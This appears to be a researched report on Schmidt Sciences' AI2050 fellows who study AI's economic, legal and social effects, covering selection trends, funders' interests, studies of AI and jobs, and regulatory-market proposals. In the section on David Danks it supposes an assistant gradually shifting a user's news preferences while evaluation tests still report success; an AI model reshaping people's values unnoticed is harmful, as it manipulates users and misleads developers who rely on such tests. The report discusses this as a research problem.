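# Research by Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellows on AI Governance, Economics and Society

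## What AI2050 funds outside computer science

AI2050 is a fellowship programme for research on artificial intelligence (AI). Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, runs and funds it. Between 2022 and 2026 it named 127 fellows, most of them computer scientists. A minority study how AI affects society. They include economists who measure its effect on work, legal scholars who design rules for AI companies, and others who organise assemblies of ordinary residents or check whether algorithms distribute public services fairly.

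The couple committed $125 million over five years to AI2050 when Schmidt Futures, an older philanthropy of theirs, launched it in February 2022. Eric Schmidt and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, co-chair the programme, and Mark Greaves is its executive director. By March 2024 the programme had moved to the new Schmidt Sciences, which grew out of Schmidt Futures' science work.

All fellows work on what Schmidt Sciences calls the motivating question: if it is 2050 and AI has turned out to be "hugely beneficial to society", which problems did people solve along the way? Fellows can still study harm, and several do, but under this premise harm is one of the problems that people solved.

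AI2050 picks its fellows through closed nominations, so researchers cannot apply. Schmidt Sciences' official list, *Fellows Community*, divides them into senior fellows, who are established researchers, and early career fellows, who are mostly postdoctoral researchers or professors without tenure. The programme generally reserves five senior and fifteen early career awards a year, though it has made more than fifteen early career awards in every year since the first. A senior award is worth about $1 million. Early career fellows in the first two cohorts could receive up to $300,000 over two years. New awards of both kinds last three years, and extra money is available for joint projects and computing.

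### The hard problems list

In *Working List of Hard Problems in AI*, last updated in June 2023, Manyika sets out ten problems to guide the awards. The first four concern AI's capabilities, its safety, and its use on large challenges such as health and climate. The other six concern society. Nine of the ten items open with "Solved", as if written in 2050, though Manyika counts staying well ahead of a problem as solving it.

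Item five covers economic questions about the future of work, competition between companies and the ownership of creative content, particularly as they affect people and countries that do not lead in AI. David Autor, a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has a project on how AI will shape employment and income, which clearly falls under this item. Item six concerns access, meaning who has the resources to develop AI, who takes part, and who gets the benefits. Item seven is responsible deployment, in which Manyika includes questions such as how to test a system, when to release its code openly, and how to adapt it to the culture and stakes of the place where people will use it.

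Item eight covers rivalry between states and between companies. Manyika's examples include autonomous weapons, treaties whose terms each side can verify, the governance of the most capable systems, and races in which developers give up safety for speed. Proposals for new kinds of AI regulation by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, belong here and under item nine, which is about how regulators, schools and civic institutions can keep pace with the technology. Item ten is about what being human means once people no longer have to struggle for a living, and it takes up the economist John Maynard Keynes's worry about what they would do with their freedom.

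These items are so broad that it is hard to think of a social science project on AI that would fit none of them. The list is therefore little help in predicting whom AI2050 will choose, but it gives a rough benchmark, since six of the ten problems lie largely outside computer science.

### The five cohorts

The share of fellows who approach AI through economics, law, politics or philosophy has always been well below 60%, and it has fallen.

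| Cohort | Senior fellows | Early career fellows | Published budget | Mainly economic, legal, political or philosophical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5 | 15 | up to $4 million (early career only) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| 2023 | 7 | 19 | up to $12.5 million | 6 of 26 (23%) |
| 2024 | 5 | 20 | up to $12 million | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| 2025 | 7 | 21 | more than $18 million | 1 of 28 (4%) |
| 2026 | 6 | 22 | up to $16 million | at least 1 of 28 (4%) |

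The 2023 budget combines two announced amounts, up to $7 million from Schmidt Futures for the senior fellows and up to $5.5 million from Schmidt Sciences (2024) for the early career fellows. Schmidt Sciences gave a single figure for the whole 2025 cohort, and Kohlhaas (2026) did the same for the 2026 cohort in *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows*. The published budgets total roughly $62.5 million, half of what the Schmidts committed, but that sum omits the first five senior fellows and any extra grants.

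The last column counts fellows whose project's main question is economic, legal, political or philosophical. Where the cohort announcements don't describe a fellow's project, classification is based on the fellow's discipline. Those counted for 2022 are the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, the political scientist Baobao Zhang, and four people who work in philosophy or law: John Tasioulas, Sina Fazelpour, Karina Vold and John Zerilli. For 2023 they are Hadfield, the economist Daniel Rock, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, and the philosophers Tobias Rees, Linda Eggert and Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Only Autor and the philosopher Raphaël Millière qualify in 2024. The only one in 2025 is Lindsey Raymond, an economist whose new post, according to MIT News' *MIT affiliates named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellows*, is partly in MIT's economics department.

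Some of these are judgement calls. A looser rule would also count the artist Stephanie Dinkins and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska, who studies digital afterlives, bringing 2023 up to eight. Sendhil Mullainathan, a senior fellow in 2026, is an economist, but *MIT affiliates named 2026 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellows* (Moore and Halpern, 2026) describes a project on turning patterns that AI detects into testable theories, which is a question about how to do science. The rule also excludes several computer scientists who study fairness or public services, so the column understates how much AI2050 spends on social questions.

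The 2026 figure is a minimum. Announcements by the fellows' universities and by ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, identify at least 19 of the 28 fellows. Of these, only David Danks, a philosopher at the University of Virginia, clearly counts toward the figure. Bailey Flanigan, who divides her post at MIT between computer science and political science, may also count. Even if both do, seven of the remaining nine fellows would have to count for the share to return to its 2022 level.

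Twelve of the first 46 fellows qualify, compared with four or five known cases among the 81 since. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. Public descriptions of the programme show a similar shift. Schmidt Futures' *Fifteen Early Career Fellows Selected to Solve Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) listed the fellows' fields as computer science, economics, political science and philosophy, while the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge researcher awarded Schmidt Sciences fellowship* summarised the 2025 projects as building AI scientists, designing safer models and improving biological and medical research. It is unclear whether the Schmidts decided on this shift or it emerged gradually from the nominators' choices.

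### Danks on AI and human values

Danks's project is a philosophical one in the newest cohort. The UVA School of Data Science's *David Danks Awarded AI2050 Senior Fellowship* gives the award as $1 million over three years and the topic as "human-AI value coevolution". Danks starts from the premise that people's values will change, whereas most work on beneficial AI tries to build systems that reflect the goals and values people already have. Technologies have changed what people care about before, and AI systems, unlike earlier machines, also learn from their users and adapt to them. The result could be a feedback loop in which people and AI change each other.

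If that is right, it is a problem for the usual way of judging whether a system serves its users. For example, an assistant might learn which news a person likes while the person's tastes slowly drift towards the news the assistant supplies best. A test that compares the assistant's choices with the person's preferences will show a close match, whichever of the two has changed. Developers who rely on that test could report success without noticing that the person's preferences have changed. It is not obvious that this change is bad, because people also change their values for good reasons, such as learning something or meeting someone. Danks would need a way to tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones, which is an old and unsolved problem in philosophy.

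He plans to combine several disciplines and produce practical guidance for people who design, develop and govern AI. The project relates to item ten of Manyika's list and to item three, on safety, which includes "normativity and plasticity" among its examples. The university announced the award on 1 October 2026, too recently for the project to have produced results.

### Which works AI2050 can take credit for

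Fellows had careers before AI2050 chose them, and most have other funders as well. So a work by a fellow may be connected with the programme in three different ways:

- *Funded work* acknowledges AI2050 money, or is the project that the fellow's page on the AI2050 site describes.
- *Work within the award period* came out while the award was running but carries neither of those signs.
- *Earlier work* came out before the award.

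Publication dates alone often can't show whether AI2050 funded a paper. A paper that appears two months into an award almost certainly began before it, and a funded paper may come out after the award ends. Award lengths also differ, since Schmidt Sciences (2024) promised its 2024 fellows two years of funding, while later fellows get three. The funder's selection of awardees' publications, which is tagged by programme, is a useful check. An AI2050 tag is good evidence of funding, but a missing tag is weak evidence against it, because the page shows only some of the awardees' work.

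AI2050 can be wrongly credited with research that a fellow did before joining the programme. Juan Perdomo is a computer scientist who studies how institutions use predictions to allocate scarce resources. The NYU Center for Data Science's *Juan C. Perdomo*, a profile that gives September 2026 as the start of his post at New York University, already credits his research with changing practice at a state department in Wisconsin. News of his AI2050 fellowship came in October 2026, after he had done that research, but anyone who looked him up afterwards could easily suppose that the programme had paid for it.

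The Wisconsin case also shows why a claim of influence on policy needs its own test. A *documented policy link* exists if an official text cites the work, the fellow testified on it, or the fellow helped write the text. A university's profile of its own professor meets none of these conditions, though it may well be true. A document from the Wisconsin department that cited the research would meet the first. The test is deliberately strict and will miss some real influence, because academics often brief officials and sit on advisory boards, and these meetings rarely leave a record of which finding, if any, changed someone's mind.

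### The funders' interests

Eric Schmidt joined Google in 2001 and was its chief executive until 2011, then stayed on as executive chairman and technical adviser, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Eric E. Schmidt*. From 2018 to 2021 he chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government on AI. Slashdot's *Google's Eric Schmidt Helped Write AI Laws Without Disclosing Investments* quotes at length from a 2022 CNBC investigation of his finances. According to the passage that Newsio carried, Schmidt and organisations linked to him invested in AI companies more than 50 times while he chaired the commission. It calls such conflicts "not unusual" and puts much of the blame on weak disclosure rules for federal advisory committees.

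Others have criticized the wider network. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, reported in *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* that he sought business ties with China's AI industry while warning Americans about it, and in *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* that he helped shape a semiconductor law that could benefit his investments. PYMNTS's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy* relayed a report that Schmidt Futures indirectly paid the salaries of some staff in the White House science office. After the commission closed, Schmidt and two of its other leaders used Schmidt money to set up the Special Competitive Studies Project. In *Playing Both Sides*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, called the project a "privatized version" of the commission. Danks has served on one of the project's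 advisory boards, according to the Jefferson Scholars Foundation's *Foundation-funded professorship brings leading AI ethics and philosophy scholar to UVA*, so at least one fellow had ties to the Schmidts' other ventures before his award.

Manyika, who compiled the list that guides the awards, works for Google, which has a great deal at stake in two of the list's subjects, competition and the governance of the most capable AI systems. He had been an unpaid adviser to Schmidt Futures since 2019, and when AI2050 launched, NBC San Diego introduced him as Google's new head of technology and society. He has since become a senior vice president at the company, which builds frontier models (AI models among the most capable of their time).

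None of this makes a fellow's finding wrong. If the funders' interests have an effect, it is more likely to be on which people and questions are chosen, which is what outsiders can see least. Agreement with Schmidt is evidently not a condition of an award, though the evidence is a single case and cannot show much more than that. Schmidt wanted government to leave the regulation of AI to the large technology companies, as Hetzner reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation* (2023). That same year, AI2050 gave a senior award to Hadfield, who wants governments to license the regulators of AI companies.

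There is less criticism of AI2050 itself. At the launch, the computer scientist Rediet Abebe of the University of California, Berkeley, was named among the first recipients, but she said she had received no award and asked for her name to be removed. VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* (2022) reported this without giving her reasons or any reply from Schmidt Futures. Her name is not on the official list.

VentureBeat nonetheless welcomed the money, arguing that too little research funding comes from outside wealthy corporations. It cited a finding that the share of AI research with corporate ties had doubled over a decade, to 79% in 2018 and 2019. That supports the case for philanthropy, though less strongly for a programme with a Google executive as co-chair. Schmidt argued that nobody in the early days of social media had expected the platforms to disrupt elections, and that the programme could help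 society prepare better for AI. By 2025 his emphasis had changed, and The American Bazaar quoted him as saying that "AI is underhyped".

AI2050's one general safeguard is a rule that the work it supports is "open-source and published". Readers can therefore expect free access to a funded paper and its code, and other researchers can check the argument or rerun the analysis. The rule does not guarantee peer review, a paper from a project that found nothing, or the release of confidential data behind a result, such as a company's payroll records. It covers only work that AI2050 paid for, which excludes much of what its fellows are known for. It also does not cover nominations, so outsiders cannot compare the projects that won with those that lost.

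## Measurements and models of AI's effect on work

The economists among the fellows are best known for their research on jobs, only some of which AI2050 funded. Daniel Rock helped assess which tasks AI could speed up. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lindsey Raymond measured what happened when a company gave its staff an AI assistant, and Brynjolfsson has since tracked young workers through payroll records. David Autor has a theory of why automation raises pay in some occupations and lowers it in others. Their results are not easy to reconcile, partly because each method misses things that another can detect.

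### Rating tasks

In *GPTs are GPTs*, Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Rock estimated how much American work could be done faster with large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The title is a pun, meaning that generative pre-trained transformers may be general-purpose technologies, like electricity. They released a first version in March 2023, before Rock became an AI2050 fellow, and *Science* published the final version in 2024. Some of his co-authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

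"GPTs are GPTs" uses O*NET, a US government database that breaks each occupation down into tasks. For every task, human raters and GPT-4 judged whether an LLM could at least halve the time needed without lowering the quality. A task is directly exposed if a plain chatbot would be enough, and indirectly exposed if the saving would need extra software built around the model. Later studies mostly use a score that gives indirectly exposed tasks half weight. For example, an occupation with ten equally important tasks, three directly exposed and four indirectly, has an exposure of 0.3 + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.5.

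The figures people usually quote are from the first version, in which the four researchers estimated that LLMs could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of US workers, and at least half of the tasks of about 19%. In *Science*, they estimated that only 1.8% of jobs could have more than half their tasks affected by an LLM alone, but that just over 46% could once they allowed for extra software, some of which nobody had built yet.

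None of these figures is a forecast of job losses. The raters did not ask whether employers would buy the software, whether the law would allow its use, or whether customers would want more of a service once it became cheaper. A lawyer who drafts contracts in half the time may lose work or take on twice as many clients, and the exposure score is the same in both cases. The scores also don't measure actual use. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, reported little correlation between exposure and records of how people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude.

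Exposure scores have not predicted employment well either. The economist Gad Levanon compared two widely used sets of scores, one of them from *GPTs are GPTs*, with recent changes in US employment. One set had a modest positive correlation with job growth (+0.28), whereas a measure of coming job losses should have a negative one.

### A staggered rollout in customer support

A study of people using AI at work is better evidence of what it can do than ratings, which are guesses. *Generative AI at Work*, by Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Raymond, is based on records of 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company. The company had introduced an assistant, built on an early OpenAI model, that read the agents' chats with customers and suggested replies, which the agents could ignore. Agents got the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in output between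 those who had it and those still waiting for it.

With the assistant, agents solved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30%, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The likely reason is that the model had learned from the best agents' conversations and spread their habits to other agents.

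This is much better evidence of cause and effect than any exposure score, though managers decided when most agents got the tool, so the timing was not random. The evidence also covers only one job at one company and does not settle what happens to employment. If each agent solves 15% more problems, about 870 agents can do the work of 1,000, so the company needs fewer people unless its customers bring it more problems.

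The study first appeared in 2023, during Brynjolfsson's award but two years before Raymond's. Brynjolfsson's AI2050 project is on a different subject, the value of free goods.

### Payroll records and young workers

Payroll records suggest that employers want fewer beginners, even if AI helps beginners most. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from ADP, which runs the payroll for roughly one in six American workers (Fortune, 2026). They followed full-time staff at a fixed set of firms, between 3.5 and 5 million people a month, from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorted occupations into five groups using the ratings from *GPTs are GPTs*.

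Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than it would have been had it also grown by 10%. This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and employment in the whole sample grew by about 6%.

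The gap arose because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, not because young workers left or lost those jobs at a higher rate. The fall is concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to do a task outright, and does not appear where they mostly use it as a helper. Brynjolfsson and colleagues regard this as their most direct evidence on the mechanism. They suggest that AI replaces knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what new graduates offer, and complements knowledge gained through practice.

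They then compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth while allowing for other differences between them. For workers aged 22 to 25, the results were as follows:

| What the comparison allows for | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points |
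| All three | −8 points (could be chance) |

Education is the hardest factor to adjust for. In the fifth of occupations least exposed to AI, no occupation has more than 35% graduates, so comparing exposed with unexposed jobs largely means comparing graduate jobs with other jobs. If AI hurts young graduates because it can do what they studied, adjusting for education hides part of AI's effect. But if something else hurt them, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, failing to adjust for education wrongly attributes that harm to AI. Payroll data alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

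There are two more reasons to be careful with the 19%. First, exposed occupations boomed early in the pandemic, and some of the later fall undid that boom, although by late 2022 they were roughly back to where they had started and they kept falling. Second, the 19% for now describes ADP's clients better than the country, because the gap is much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large national survey. From 2022 to 2024 the gap was about 2 points in the survey, which could be chance, and 13 in the ADP sample. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services. They disagree most on education, health and public administration, where young workers in exposed jobs did better than others in the survey. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain part of the disagreement.

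The headline figure is also calculated differently now, so 13%, 16% and 19% are not one rising series. Earlier versions of the paper gave the first two figures, after removing anything that affected a whole firm's hiring. The 2026 version leads with 19%, from a plain comparison that removes nothing, on the grounds that it requires no modelling choices. That is a fair argument, but Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, also acknowledge that the firm-level estimates became more sensitive to technical choices after they improved their data.

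The paper's funding note lists the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, and not AI2050. ADP also supports the lab and had the right to review the paper to protect confidential information. Outsiders cannot get the raw records, but the lab publishes updated results on its *Canaries dashboard*.

### The dispute over what the payroll records mean

Studies of the whole labour market have found very little effect from AI. The Yale researchers found that the shares of Americans in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI hardly changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the early years of computers and the internet, but the faster change began before ChatGPT. The researchers wrote in Brookings that their method would detect a large disruption but might miss a small one.

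These findings conflict less than they appear to. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so a large shortfall among some of them barely changes the total, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find no widespread displacement. In Fortune's *The Gen Z hiring nightmare is real* (2025), Martha Gimbel, one of the Yale researchers, spoke of "very specific impacts in very targeted populations" and said she thought a slowing economy mattered more for most young job seekers.

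Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) is a stronger challenge, because they knew which workers used AI. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 Danish workplaces and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung* describes the effect they found on pay and hours as "a precise and stubborn zero". Humlum and Vestergaard's estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than about 2%. But they surveyed people who already had jobs, whereas the American gap comes from people firms did not hire. Their data also cover the first years of chatbots, and the American gap has grown since.

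Evidence on recent graduates is mixed. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent US graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, compared either with older graduates or with young people without degrees. According to *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, employment among new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI fell by 5 percentage points at first and their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. These findings can both be true, because a software graduate who takes a job in a shop is not unemployed, and a fall in a few subjects may not show up in an average across all subjects.

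Economists at Google offered rising interest rates as another explanation. US rates began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, and expensive borrowing discourages hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that the jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. They also found the gap both in occupations that are sensitive to rates and in those that are not. This seems a good but incomplete answer, because their measure of sensitivity rests on data from before 2020, mostly reflects industries that produce goods, and does not separate young workers from old.

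They conceded that the fall becomes noticeable only in 2024 once they allow for changes in each firm's overall employment, and that earlier declines were at least partly due to other causes. A later start is more consistent with AI being a cause, since few firms could have reorganised their hiring around ChatGPT within weeks of its release. But the 19% figure is measured from November 2022, so it includes a period of decline that they do not attribute to AI alone.

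Something is holding back entry-level hiring in office jobs exposed to AI. "Whatever it is, it's not going away," Brynjolfsson told Fortune. AI is plausibly part of the cause, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how large a part.

### Autor's theory of expertise

In *Expertise* (2025), Autor and Neil Thompson argue that automation's effect on a job depends on which tasks a machine takes over, whereas an exposure score treats all tasks alike. They define expertise as scarce knowledge or skill needed to do a valued task. Some tasks in a job need more expertise than others. If a machine takes over the easier tasks, the remaining work is harder on average, so fewer people can do the job and pay rises. If it takes over the harder ones, more people qualify and pay falls.

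This example simplifies the model and uses invented numbers. An occupation has four tasks, with difficulties of 2, 2, 6 and 6. People can do the job if their skill at least equals the average difficulty. Employers hire everyone who qualifies and pay $5 an hour for each point of average difficulty.

| | Remaining tasks | Average difficulty | Hourly pay | People employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 2, 2, 6, 6 | 4 | $20 | 1,000 |
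| Machine takes the easy tasks | 6, 6 | 6 | $30 | 600 |
| Machine takes the hard tasks | 2, 2 | 2 | $10 | 1,500 |

The machine does half of the tasks in both cases, so the two cases would look identical in a simple count of automated tasks. Employers may also need fewer hours of human work when machines do half of it, which could reduce employment in either case. Autor and Thompson treat that as a separate effect, which the example leaves out.

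To test the theory, they compared official descriptions of hundreds of US occupations from the late 1970s with descriptions from 2018, to see which tasks had disappeared and which were new. They rated a task as more expert if its description used rarer words, on the principle that specialised work needs them. Pay had risen and employment had fallen in occupations that lost mainly inexpert tasks, and the reverse had happened in those that lost expert tasks. Accounting clerks and inventory clerks, for example, both lost routine work to computers, but accounting clerks became fewer and better paid, while inventory clerks became more numerous and worse paid.

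This explains the old puzzle of why computers often raised pay in routine jobs while reducing the number of people doing them. The evidence is a correlation over four decades, and it uses rare words as a rough measure of skill. LLMs may not affect work the way earlier software did. The support assistant at the software company Brynjolfsson studied gave beginners some of the experts' know-how, which under this theory should open the job to more people and lower its pay. Yet firms in the ADP data hire fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI, and base pay has barely changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that gains and losses in expertise may be cancelling each other out, or that pay adjusts slowly.

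*Expertise* counts as funded work. According to Schmidt Sciences' page *David Autor*, Autor's AI2050 project is to formalise this framework, because officials and donors keep asking for "labor-augmenting" technology without a definition that developers could act on. The theory provides one, but it implies that a tool that makes one occupation more expert may make another less so.

### Valuing free goods

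Brynjolfsson's own AI2050 project is about what consumers gain from AI. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts goods at their price, so a free chatbot or encyclopaedia adds almost nothing to GDP, however useful people find it. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* describes his alternative, GDP-B, where the B stands for benefits.

The method measures the value of a service by offering people money to give it up. Researchers might offer one person $20 to give up Facebook for a month, offer other people different amounts, and carry out some of the deals so that everyone has a reason to answer honestly. The amount that half of the users would accept is the service's median value. For Facebook, it was about $48 a month in an experiment that Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers published in 2019, before Brynjolfsson's award. The AI2050 project aims to extend the method to a basket of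 goods that represents the whole economy. One difficulty is that values from separate experiments can't simply be added together, because a person might want little money to give up one of two search engines but a great deal to give up both.

### Use by government

The task ratings have the clearest link to policy, documented in an official text that names the work. Staff at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US agency that projects employment by occupation, explained in a presentation how they identified the jobs that generative AI was most likely to affect. They started with an older set of exposure scores and later updated it with those from *GPTs are GPTs*. AI2050 deserves little credit for this research because Rock began it before his award.

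The Bureau of Labor Statistics has since introduced categories of AI exposure for occupations in its *Employment Projections* (2026), published on 27 August. According to Nordqvist (2026), in *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI*, the categories run from low to very high and draw on five outside measures, two of which use records of what people do with AI. TechInformed reported the agency's warning that the categories are not forecasts and do not distinguish between AI automating work and AI helping people do it. Consistent with this warning, the agency expects computer and mathematical jobs, many of them highly exposed, to grow by 7% over ten years, about twice the rate for all jobs. The categories were in use in late 2026, and the next projections were due in 2027.

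Brynjolfsson also co-chaired the committee that wrote *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, a 2024 report requested by Congress from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The report calls for better data on AI and jobs, but no agency has to follow this advice.

Other governments and politicians want similar data, though their interest is harder to trace to a fellow. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the statistical agencies to study AI's effect on the labour market. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill to make companies report layoffs due to AI, but it does not appear to have become law. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) have already worked with California's employment department on the *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, which looks for AI-related job losses in claims for unemployment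 benefit. These claims can reveal layoffs, but graduates whom nobody has hired usually cannot claim, so the tracker would largely miss the pattern in the payroll records.

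## Proposals for AI law and for competition between states

The fellows who study law and politics mostly propose rules and institutions. No experiment shows whether an unpassed law would work, but readers can check the reasoning and see what legislatures did with the proposals. The best-known proposal is Gillian Hadfield's regulatory markets. California passed a version in September 2026 that omits the requirement that would create a market.

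### How a regulatory market works

In a regulatory market, the government decides what companies must achieve, and licensed private regulators work out how. Hadfield introduced the idea in her 2017 book, *Rules for a Flat World*, and applied it to AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), written with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. Both works predate her 2023 AI2050 award. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Gillian Hadfield*, her AI2050 project is on a different subject, how to build AI that understands and respects human norms.

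In *Regulatory Markets* (2023, updated version published in a law journal in 2026), Hadfield and Clark argue that current approaches fail in one of two ways. Governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules themselves, and they fall behind when they try. If they rely on industry standards instead, they hand political choices, such as what counts as fair treatment, to people whom voters cannot remove. For example, one international AI standard calls for businesses to set objectives such as fairness but lets them decide what those objectives mean in practice.

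Self-driving cars show how the alternative would work:

1. Government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate.
2. Private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, apply for a licence by showing that their methods can achieve it.
3. Every carmaker must choose a licensed regulator and pay for its services. The regulator might demand the cars' data and use AI to detect risky driving, and it can fine its clients.
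4. Government audits the regulators, for instance by comparing accident rates among their clients. It can suspend, restrict or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients do badly.

Carmakers could switch regulators, so regulators would compete on cost and convenience. They are not supposed to compete on safety, because the government sets the safety level they must all meet.

Hadfield and Clark also apply the design to frontier models and biological weapons. Developers would have to hire a licensed company to red-team each model, or attack it in search of dangerous behaviour. A government expert group would judge whether that company's methods justify high confidence that the model would not help terrorists make such weapons. More specific measures could follow as knowledge improved.

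Both authors have had ties to companies that such regulators would oversee. Clark works at Anthropic, and Hadfield advised OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, according to her website. They think industry is ready for the idea because even Eric Schmidt, in a 2024 essay, supported a market in AI testing companies.

### Would companies choose the most lenient regulator?

A company that chooses and pays its own regulator has a reason to pick one that finds few problems. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave high ratings to risky investments whose issuers were paying them. Hadfield and Clark discuss this case themselves, along with the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which followed years of underfunded government oversight.

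They reply that government must make the threat of losing a licence credible. They think this may be easier than regulating companies directly, because an agency would watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and regulators would have an incentive to report rivals who cheat. But they concede that the design cannot make up for a government that does not want to regulate, and that agencies would still need money and technical staff.

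The more a regulator gains from leniency, the more credible the threat of losing its licence must be. For example, if going easy on clients earns a regulator an extra $2 million a year and its licence is worth $20 million, leniency pays unless the yearly chance of losing the licence is above 10%. An agency would need to detect cheating often and be willing to close a regulator over it, which is hard if only two or three firms can do the work.

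Frontier AI is an awkward place to start using competition between regulators. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that such competition may fail where only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI, and few companies build frontier models. Outcomes are also hard to measure. An agency can learn from accident rates within months which regulator of self-driving cars is too lenient, but attacks with biological weapons are so rare that a careless red-teaming company could keep a clean record for years. The agency would have to judge the company's methods instead of its results, and so would need much of the expertise it was supposed to find elsewhere.

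Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han tested the incentives with a game-theory model in *Both Eyes Open* (2023). They found that paying regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour can backfire, because companies adjust their behaviour to how closely regulators look, which leaves regulators little reason to improve their methods. They recommend paying regulators by default and withholding payment when a regulator misses something it should have caught. This would address leniency more directly, but it again requires government to find out what the regulator missed.

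### Registering models and identifying agents

Two of Hadfield's other proposals are more modest and would help under almost any system of regulation. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023), she, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed that developers of the largest models register them with the government and confidentially disclose information about them. Officials would then know which models exist and who is responsible for them, though registration would not make a model safe. China already requires developers of some algorithms to register them and file a safety self-assessment.

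The main difficulty is deciding which models to register. A threshold based on size becomes outdated as developers learn to make smaller models more capable, and registration does little about copies of a model that anyone can download.

Hadfield's other proposal concerns AI agents, which act for people, for example by buying goods or negotiating. AI Frontiers' *Gillian Hadfield* summarises her case for an "Agent ID" that would make agents accountable to the legal and financial systems. If an agent orders goods and nobody pays, the seller needs to know whom to sue. An identifier linking each agent to a person or company would solve that problem for honest users, but dishonest users would leave it off, so banks and shops would have to refuse agents without one.

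### From regulatory markets to SB 813

The idea reached legislators partly through other people's proposals. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) names Hadfield and Clark's article among its largest inspirations. It made the system voluntary and proposed protecting participating developers from some lawsuits. California's Senate Bill 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, contained a similar bargain. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, certification by an approved private body could have helped protect a developer from civil liability.

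The bill then changed a great deal, and by January 2026 it would have created a state commission on AI standards, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). Trade associations objected, and the California Chamber of Commerce argued that seven commissioners could not know enough about every industry that uses AI, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The legislature dropped the commission, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed what remained on 9 September 2026.

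GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text. The law gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The company being assessed may pay the verifier at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing verifiers, taking into account factors such as conflicts of interest, false statements and poor security. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit that followed an approved standard counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case, leaving little of the original protection from liability.

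SB 813 states that no company has to hire a verifier, so the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars anyone not on it from carrying out certain audits from then on, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). California will therefore approve auditors without requiring companies to use them. In July 2026, Illinois required large frontier developers to commission an independent audit every year, but it did not create a licence for auditors. Hadfield and Clark's design needs both a system for approving auditors and a requirement that companies use them.

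| Measure | Must developers hire an outside assessor? | Does government approve assessors? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | Yes | Law; main deadlines in 2028 and 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year | No | Law |
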